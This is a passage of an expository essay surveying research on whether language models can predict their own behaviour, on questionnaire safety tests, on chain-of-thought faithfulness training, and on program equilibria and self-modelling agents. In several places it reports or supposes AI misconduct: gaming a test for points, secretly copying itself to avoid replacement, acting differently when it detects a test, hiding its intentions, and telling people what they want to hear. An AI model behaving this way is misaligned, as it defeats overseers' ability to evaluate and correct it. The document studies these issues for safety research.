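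The simplest evidence comes from changing whom the question is about. When a model was shown the exact items, its answers about AI agents in general (0.28) predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself (0.24), since the difference is within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better, at 0.35, but this comparison is a little unfair because those answers were averaged, which cancels some of their individual errors.

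A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with every other model's. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, they would match the model's own behaviour noticeably better than they matched the others'. The answers correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

Records of past behaviour gave a similar result. A model given its own measured rates on some conditions scored 0.19 when predicting the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 using the same records. In a further check, models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records.

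These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the individual share of each behaviour as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. For exam accuracy it was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard.

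The demographic-bias test is more informative because its individual share was about 0.76 and the model saw the complete questions. The model's forecasts about itself and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26, and the other models' forecasts scored 0.29. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models, though, a model's item-based forecasts still added a little information, mainly on this test and the one about giving in. It is therefore safer to conclude that the forecasts are mostly generic than that they are entirely generic. The added information could reflect self-knowledge or only a good reading of the questions.

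Forecasts reliably changed when the question mentioned the model itself. For harmful behaviours, models' forecasts about themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts about AI agents in general. Models tended to answer questions about themselves by stating a policy, such as "I would not", whereas they answered the general question with an estimate of frequency. The lower forecasts were sometimes closer to the actual rate. For picking wrong answers to earn points, forecasts about AI agents in general were 31 points too high on average, while models' forecasts about themselves were only 2 points too low.

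The larger models did not predict themselves detectably better, though the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Fine-tuning helped Llama-3.3-70B with a narrower task, raising its accuracy at predicting features of its next response to a single prompt from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its forecasts of how it tends to behave barely improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model directly on its measured rates also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Idealised agents whose self-predictions influence their actions face the same circularity.

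### From a questionnaire to an agent

Many safety tests present a model with a hypothetical moral dilemma or dangerous opportunity, offer a few options, and score its choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such scores are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave.

The inference holds only if the model's answers carry over when developers place it in a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and incoming information. Behaviour in the tested situations must also carry over to the many others the agent will meet.

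Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the scaffold. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. A deployed agent would instead have to notice one email about the replacement among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, and work out for itself that it could copy files. It would also act in many small steps, each of which might look harmless, and respond to what happened along the way. Its scaffold might prompt it to plan, or give it memories of earlier work.

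A short answer could still be informative in two ways. The description might put the model in the same internal state as the real situation would, so that its answer is in effect the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with findings that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers and that models can often distinguish a test from real use. Alternatively, the model might recognise the situation as hypothetical and predict its own conduct. The answer would then be informative only if the prediction were accurate and the model reported it honestly.

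Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that models know how they would behave. A model's own behaviour can't appear in the text it first learns from, because the model doesn't exist yet, and later training gives it little reason to learn to predict itself. A brief description also covers many possible situations. If an agent would leak confidential files in 1% of the situations that fit a description, "I would not leak them" is the best one-line forecast, but the agent would still leak files about 100 times in 10,000 such situations. A model's answer may also be dishonest, because models often tell people what they want to hear, and a capable model might hide its intentions.

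Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite direct and worrying evidence from studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, without any special trick to get past their training. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence they use is less relevant because it shows that agents can do more, not that they are inclined to do different things. For instance, they report that access to tools raised a model's accuracy on a set of time-related questions to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools.

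People have the same trouble with hypothetical choices, even though they have a lifetime of watching themselves act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) in which participants could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who faced only a hypothetical version were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse, and answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what people did in the real one. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) also found large gaps between hypothetical and real moral choices, but the gaps narrowed when the hypothetical question included more context. Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar improvement when models could read the exact items.

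A defender of questionnaires can reply that a test may be useful even if respondents lack accurate self-knowledge. A personality questionnaire is valid if people who score as outgoing behave that way, even if they all exaggerate. Similarly, a safety questionnaire might rank models correctly even if every agent behaved worse than its answers suggested. Blandfort and Pawar do not refute this, because they compared conditions within each model and did not test whether answers rank models by risk. They also cite several studies in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings.

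This is a good reply in principle, but somebody has to show that the ranking holds. It can't hold where every model gives the same denial, as on the forbidden-tool test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is empirical. They suggest training models to have a known dangerous tendency, putting them in various scaffolds, and seeing whether the assessment detects it. They allow that questionnaires may already be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat. Until somebody validates them for agents, a good score is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

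### Training a model to explain its answers predictively

A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can also contain claims about what it would do in other circumstances. If the model writes that it chose B because B follows from the evidence, a reader will expect it to choose B again when irrelevant details change. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use such expectations to judge and improve the traces.

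Most of their tests add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The altered question is the same one without the cue. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. A second language model, the observer, reads the cued question and the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the model answers without the cue.
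3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to be explicit about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The process then repeats for several rounds.

Another observer sees the answer but not the reasoning. Comparing the two observers shows whether the reasoning helped or misled the one who saw it, and Hase and Potts weight the training examples accordingly. They penalise the model for reasoning that hides a cue's influence or claims an influence that wasn't there, but not for following the cue.

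In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. The model answers yes when the user gives no opinion. Before training, it answers no when the user's opinion is included and justifies this by moral standards. After training, it writes that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would therefore answer yes, but that it will adjust its answer to the user's opinion. An observer can now predict from the explanation how the model would answer if the user gave no opinion.

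Hase and Potts score the observer with the formula

√(share of real influences detected × share of unaffected answers correctly identified)

An observer that always assumes the cue affected the answer scores zero, because it never identifies an unaffected answer. On four sets of questions, training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points. On the set of logic problems, the share of influences detected rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by no more than one or two points.

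Telling a model to reason faithfully, or describing the test to it, worked much less well than rewriting. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while generating many traces and rewarding the good ones took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on kinds of cues that were not in the training data.

The gains were much smaller when the altered question was a new but related one, such as one asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. The observer's accuracy rose by about two points on the logic problems. On two of the four question sets, the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning, and accuracy did not improve on a general-knowledge exam. Training on cues did not help with these related questions, and training on related questions did not help with cues.

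Cues that argued against an option were another weakness. Training a larger Qwen model raised its score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A model that had learned to track influences on its answers in general should have done better on the cues against. It may have learned something narrower, closer to admitting when it goes along with a suggestion.

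Useful reasoning does not have to describe the process that produced the answer, because the training rewards any text that lets an observer predict correctly. Still, "I would have said yes without your remark" is a counterfactual claim about the model itself, and researchers can check it by removing the remark. Blandfort and Pawar's models made broader claims about their tendencies, which take many runs to check.

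### What the agent would have done after a different step

A developer may want to know how a particular episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent in a text game bribes a guard and then chooses from a menu to thank him. To find out what it would have chosen after threatening the guard instead, the developer can edit the earlier action and run the model again. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a different choice in the new run could result from the threat or just from different random draws.

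One solution is to keep the random draws the same and change only the earlier text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that doing this word by word can give meaningless results. For example, after the threat, option 2 might be to attack the guard. Draws that favoured the symbol "2" the first time may favour it again, even though it now stands for a different action.

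The method works with a higher-level feature of the agent's action that matters to the user, such as whether it is friendly or hostile. It identifies that feature in what the agent did, infers what the feature would have been in the changed episode, and generates an action to match. In experiments on text games and text generation, this gave more consistent counterfactuals than the word-by-word approach, with fewer unwanted side effects.

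The user still has to choose the feature, and two reasonable choices could lead to different answers. Someone also has to decide how to carry the randomness in the original episode over to the imagined one. Two rules for doing this can give the same attack rate across many runs but different answers about whether the agent would have attacked in this one, and running the model again can't show which is right.

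## Programs that simulate each other before choosing

A program that has another program's code can run it to predict what the other would do. This works badly when the other program also runs the first program's code to predict it.

The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice, and care only about their own payoff:

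| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

In a program game, players submit programs that choose for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

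The players compare programs they could actually submit, so they avoid the impossible premises of the five-and-ten problem. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has worked on these games, says this outside view makes the question less philosophical. He adds that it is still unclear how the best program to submit relates to what a program should choose from its own point of view.

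An obvious program to submit runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If the other player sees this program before replying, their best reply is a program that cooperates, which earns them 3 instead of 1.

But suppose both players submit the copying program. Program A chooses by running program B. B's first step is to run A, whose first step is to run B, and so on. Each run waits for the result of the next, so none ever returns an answer, even on a faster computer.

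### Cooperating only with exact copies

A program can avoid the loop by comparing the code without running it. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so the pair is an equilibrium. Several researchers found this program independently, starting in the 1980s.

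The equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the exact text of the programs. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately are very unlikely to write identical ones.

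Checking for exact copies can also support unequal outcomes. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects unless the two texts match. If they match, it cooperates 60% of the time as player 1 and always cooperates as player 2. Player 1 then averages 3.8 and player 2 averages 1.8. Player 2 has no reason to switch to another program, because player 1's program would then always defect and player 2 would earn at most 1.

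In general, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about it, though game theorists often treat it as good news, because it allows many bad equilibria as well as good ones.

### Cooperating on proof

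*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots seem to face the same loop as two copying programs, since each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. Löb's theorem, which led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller bill, gets them out of it:

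1. Suppose PA proves that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two FairBots can cooperate without being copies of each other, even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

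However, the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, provided they search long enough, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot, which needs a proof before it will cooperate. The argument is the same four steps as above, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

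A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and where it stops can change its choice. If the generous program considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for searches of limited length, so two FairBots that each search far enough still cooperate.

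FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

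The added test needs a stronger proof system. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot never finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. That proof would have a false conclusion, but PA can't rule it out because PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot as a proxy for whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Oesterheld finds this test somewhat hacky because DefectBot is a different program, and an opponent may treat it differently. But testing this directly would require working out what would follow if PrudentBot defected, when it may be provable that PrudentBot does not. This brings back the logical counterfactuals that the players avoided by choosing programs from outside.

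It is also not obvious that a program should exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld describes a player who chooses at random from a series of programs. The simplest is CooperateBot, the next cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one checks how the opponent behaves against the one before. If a program exploits CooperateBot, the next program in the series would defect against it. However, most CooperateBots in a tournament are more likely to come from a clumsy programmer than from a player like this.

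A more practical weakness of all these programs is that they have to prove things about their opponents. This may be hard or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, even though running the network is easy.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes the copying program by giving it a way to stop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent with its own code as input and copies the result. Later papers call this program the ε-grounded FairBot.

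Suppose two grounded FairBots, A and B, play each other, each with ε = 0.1. A has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it runs B, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A. Eventually, one of these runs cooperates without starting another. Each run above it copies that move, up to the original A. B goes through its own chain in the same way, so both always cooperate.

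A chain has 1/ε runs on average, which here is ten (the real program and nine simulations). About 12% of chains exceed 20 runs (0.9²⁰), and about 1% exceed 44.

Against a grounded FairBot, DefectBot gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

With ε = 0.1, DefectBot averages 1.4 and the grounded FairBot averages 0.9. Unlike the proof-based FairBot, the grounded FairBot can therefore lose to a defector, but it loses little when ε is small.

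Two grounded FairBots are not always in equilibrium when ε is below 1/2. DefectBot then scores 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3, but a program that defects only sometimes can do better than DefectBot.

Let q be the probability that the opponent defects against the grounded FairBot. The simulated opponent and the real one run the same code on the same input, so both defect with probability q, but they use separate random draws. The grounded FairBot's move therefore doesn't depend on what the opponent really does this time. It cooperates with probability

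c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − ε)q

When the opponent cooperates, it averages 3c. When it defects, it averages 5c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Its overall average is

(1 − q) × 3c + q × (1 + 4c) = 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the last two terms can be positive, so no opponent averages more than the 3 it gets by always cooperating. This holds for every program that halts, because q is the only feature of the program that affects its average payoff. If ε is above 1/3, the middle term is positive and outweighs the last term when q is small enough. A program that occasionally defects then averages more than 3, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

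| ε | Average chain | DefectBot's average | Best average for any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 runs | 1.04 | 3, by never defecting |
| 0.1 | 10 runs | 1.4 | 3, by never defecting |
| 1/3 | 3 runs | 2.33 | 3, by never defecting |
| 0.4 | 2.5 runs | 2.6 | 3.02, by defecting 1 time in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 runs | 3 | 3.13, by defecting half the time |

The limit of 1/3 depends on the payoffs. In the version that Oesterheld describes to Filan, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, and the same calculation gives a limit of 2/3.

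### The match with repeated games

Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, and each run above it corresponds to a later one.

This gives another way to find the limit on ε. Imagine a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. A player facing tit for tat who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in that round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, tit for tat defects and the player gets 0 instead of 3. That round takes place with probability 1 − ε, so the defection doesn't pay if

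2 ≤ 3(1 − ε)

which again means that ε is at most 1/3.

DefectBot's average matches too. A constant defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are (1 − ε)/ε later rounds on average, so its expected total is 5 + (1 − ε)/ε. Dividing this by the game's average length of 1/ε rounds gives 1 + 4ε.

Because of this correspondence, a designer can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs if the strategies respond only to the opponent's last move. A strategy that defects forever after a single defection needs a longer memory, which the original program lacks because it runs only one simulation at a time.

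Filan objects that long chains of simulation are wasteful, since two programs that will certainly cooperate may simulate each other a hundred times first. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. Critch and colleagues argue that proof can be made more efficient than mutual simulation, because a program can first look for proofs that would cut such loops short. Proof may be more efficient for short, readable programs, but it helps little if nobody can prove anything useful about the opponent.

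Players don't all have to use the same approach. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines what happens when different kinds of program meet. For example, one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a grounded FairBot, it finds this proof easily, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's choice. Both programs therefore cooperate.

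### Three players and a shared source of randomness

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that extending this approach to three players fails if each program simulates both opponents. If each program has a probability ε = 0.1 of acting without simulating, it starts 1.8 simulations on average. Those start a total of 3.24 more, which in turn start 5.8. Because simulations multiply faster than they end, the chance that a program ever finishes is only 1 in 9.

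A program can instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees a defection can punish it by defecting against everyone, but not in games where the punishment must target a particular player.

Cooper and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two firms and an umpire. Each firm can share, which gives all three players 3, or keep 8 for itself. The umpire can do nothing or move 3 from one firm to the other. If both firms share, everyone gets 6. A firm that stops sharing gains 5. To deter this, the umpire has to take 3 from that firm, and the other firm has to stop sharing too, which costs the first firm another 3. But an umpire that simulates one firm and sees it keep the money can't tell whether that firm cheated or was punishing the other firm for cheating in a deeper simulation.

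The solution that Cooper and colleagues propose is for all the programs to read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε, and the count of numbers before it sets how many earlier rounds the program simulates. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04:

1. Two numbers come before 0.04, so each real program simulates two earlier rounds.
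2. For the first round, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting at 0.04. They make their opening moves without simulating anything.
3. For the second round, it runs them all on the list starting at 0.35. They simulate the first round and respond to it.
4. The real program responds to both rounds.

Every simulation uses a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process has to end. The umpire can now see which firm cheated first. Many simulations are duplicates, and repeating them all makes the expected running time infinite for small ε. If the programs store their results, three players need only three simulations for each round, and the expected running time is finite.

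With shared randomness, programs like these can sustain any payoffs the players can reach together, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This is almost everything that exact-copy programs can sustain, and differences in spelling or spacing don't matter. The players must agree on a source of random numbers and, for the match with repeated games to be exact, on the value of ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their behavior is harder to predict.

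### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list, each program can use its own list for all the simulations it runs. Its simulated history is then consistent, but differs from the other programs' histories, so two players may fail to punish a defector at the same time.

This doesn't matter for the umpire and the firms, because each punishment works separately. Suppose a firm cheats with probability q. The umpire and the other firm each detect this with probability at least (1 − ε)q. The cheating firm gains 5q and loses at least 6(1 − ε)q, so cheating leaves it worse off if ε is below 1/6.

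Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which the players do need to punish a defector together. Three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time and uses its random numbers so that all the simulations in one opponent's history show the same choice. Each opponent then sees a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other. If each hires lawyers whenever it sees a defection, both do so only 9 times in 16. The first pirate gets 9 in those cases and averages 13 in the rest, so its overall average is 10.75, compared with 10 for cooperating. The others can't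 prevent this gain by defecting instead.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating. Exact-copy programs, which read each other's code as text, can do so in this game, although that method is fragile.

Sometimes a player can do better by running more simulations. Suppose a sender can keep $3 or pass it to a receiver, who gets $6 and can return $4 or keep everything. The receiver's program keeps everything with probability q. If the sender simulates it once and passes the money only if the simulated receiver returns $4, the receiver averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. With q = 1/4 this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If the sender simulates it twice and passes the money only if it returns $4 both times, the receiver averages only $1.69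 with q = 1/4, and no value of q earns it more than $2.

### Paying to simulate

The sender's simulations did not reduce its payoff, and each showed only what the receiver might do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and can hire an AI from a company, Bobble, to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect and take all $150,000. Bobble lets Alice see part of the code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to simulate the AI. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the payoffs are:

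| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, and trust only if the AI cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, she walks out, because Bobble would gain by defecting if she trusted it. When she can simulate it for a fee, there is an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate. Alice can't simulate every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would do better to save the fee. She also can't always trust Bobble, because it would then defect.

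Both therefore choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between its two options. If Bobble defects with probability p, Alice's average payoff in thousands of dollars is 25 − 125p if she trusts and 18 − 25p if she simulates. These are equal when p is 0.07. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates and, if it defects, an average of 150 times the probability that Alice trusts blindly. These are equal when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with her walking out.

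If the fee fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which the fee doesn't affect. Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. If the fee rose above $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear, because Alice would do better by walking out.

Being able to simulate another player doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when simulating takes little effort. If Alice expects Bobble to defect, she has no reason to spend effort on a simulation that would confirm it, so she walks out, and this outcome is still an equilibrium.

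Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games like this one, where the only obstacle is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.

Simulation can also harm the player who does it. Suppose Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right, with Row's payoff first:

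| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with left whatever Row does, so Row plays down and gets 2, while Column gets 1. If Row always simulates Column first, this lets Column commit to right, knowing that Row will see the choice and respond with up. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2.

Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on keeping something private. For instance, an AI might open a joint account with a partner only if it can choose a password that the partner doesn't know. A partner who could simulate the AI would learn the password and could empty the account, so the AI would refuse, and both would lose the benefit. In some games, both players do best when the simulation fee is above zero but not too high to pay.

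These results assume that the simulated player can't tell a simulation from the real game, or at least can't act on the difference. If Bobble's AI could do both, it would cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game with Alice's savings, and her $7,000 would buy her nothing. This is a serious limitation for AI systems based on language models, which can often distinguish a test from real use.

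## Agents that predict themselves and others together

Programs that simulate each other need each other's code, but agents meeting for the first time have only the record of what each has done so far. Each has to predict the other while the other is predicting it.

Suppose two shops, North and South, set their prices every morning without seeing each other's. North's best price depends on South's, and South chooses its price by predicting North's. North therefore has to predict South's prediction, which depends on what South thinks North expects, and so on without end. North could stop after three levels, but its forecast may then be wrong if South goes to four. If each shop assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply than it does, at least one of them is mistaken.

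### A grain of truth

A Bayesian agent in an unknown world keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a weight. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action. The agent raises the weights of hypotheses that predicted well and plans using the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

If the true hypothesis is on the list with any positive weight, the agent has what game theorists call a grain of truth. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the agent's expected extra surprise over all time, compared with someone who knew the truth, is at most log₂(1/w) bits, or about 10 bits for a weight of one in a thousand.

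In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues explain why this condition is hard to meet when the world contains another learner. Suppose North's list has two hypotheses, that South always charges £10 and that South copies North's last price. South is a Bayesian agent too, and its real pricing rule, which is the best response to its own list of hypotheses about North, isn't on North's list. If a designer adds that rule, North's beliefs change, and so does North's best pricing rule, which may now be missing from South's list. Adding it there changes South's rule again. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the agents that plan with them.

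An agent can consider a very long list of possible environments and still omit the one it is in. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers roughly every environment that a program could generate. But no program can reproduce AIXI's own choices, because they require unlimited computation. AIXI's list therefore omits any world that contains a second AIXI.

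AIXI also treats its policy as something outside the world. Its hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions, but not where those actions come from. If North worked this way, it could learn that South tends to undercut it, but it could never treat its own choice of price as evidence about South's, even if both shops had bought the same pricing software.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

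One way to complete the list uses an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally, an oracle answers questions only about machines that don't use it. Questions about machines that do use it require a more powerful oracle, questions about machines that use that one require another, and so on.

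A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

The exception is needed because a machine can be programmed to contradict the oracle. Suppose a machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2. This equals the threshold, which is the one case where the oracle may answer randomly. If the threshold were 0.3,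 the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

The same trick stops the regress between two players, so neither has to work through the levels one by one. Suppose Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads, and acts on the answer. If Anna were more likely to show heads, Ben would always show tails, so Anna would always show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that she favours tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent solution is that both show heads half the time, and the oracle brings this about by answering each player at random.

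Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate some of them by making guesses that approach the right values, though nobody can tell how close a guess is or when to stop the program. Leike and colleagues also used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that still treat their own policies as outside the world.

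If a machine runs forever without producing an output, these oracles must still assign the missing probability to 0 or 1, and they may do so arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which the oracle answers questions only about the agents' own predictor, and machines that never finish don't count. This alternative requires all the agents to start with the same weights and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

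### Hypotheses about whole universes

Leike and colleagues had already shown how to give ordinary Bayesian agents a grain of truth, meaning a prior that assigns nonzero probability to how the other agents actually behave. An agent therefore doesn't need to include itself in its hypotheses to predict others consistently. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own hypotheses so that its actions can be evidence about the other agents.

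Each hypothesis in the framework describes a complete universe, including the agent. It gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations, so an embedded Bayesian agent predicts both. After each action, the agent gives more weight to universes in which that action was likely, then updates again on what it observes.

To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it. Suppose it is about to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives these weights to four universes:

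| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0.4 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.1 |

The agent cooperates in two of these universes, which have a total weight of 0.5. Conditional on the agent cooperating, the probability that the other player also cooperates is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Conditional on the agent defecting, that probability is 0.2. Neither move affects the other in any of the four universes. The moves are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues write that such an agent acts as though its choice decided which universe it lives in.

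Conditioning requires every action to have a positive probability, a property called a grain of uncertainty. One universe in which everything happens at random is enough to provide it.

The agent can also use its self-predictions to plan. In one version, it looks one step ahead and estimates the rest of its reward by assuming that it will go on behaving as it predicts. This improves on its predicted behavior by one step. As the agent learns to predict that improvement, looking one step ahead improves on the new prediction too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this process converges to full planning only under an extra condition. They report that the condition does not hold for the simplicity-based weights discussed below. An agent that gradually plans further ahead doesn't need the condition.

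### Playing against a twin

In the twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player runs the same program or a similar one. With the payoffs from the program games (5, 3, 1 and 0), suppose the agent gives probability c to its twin making the same move, whichever move that is. An agent that conditions on its action expects:

- 3c from cooperating, since it gets 3 if the twin matches and 0 if not
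- c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c from defecting, since it gets 1 if the twin matches and 5 if not

It prefers to cooperate when 3c > 5 − 4c, which means that c must be greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

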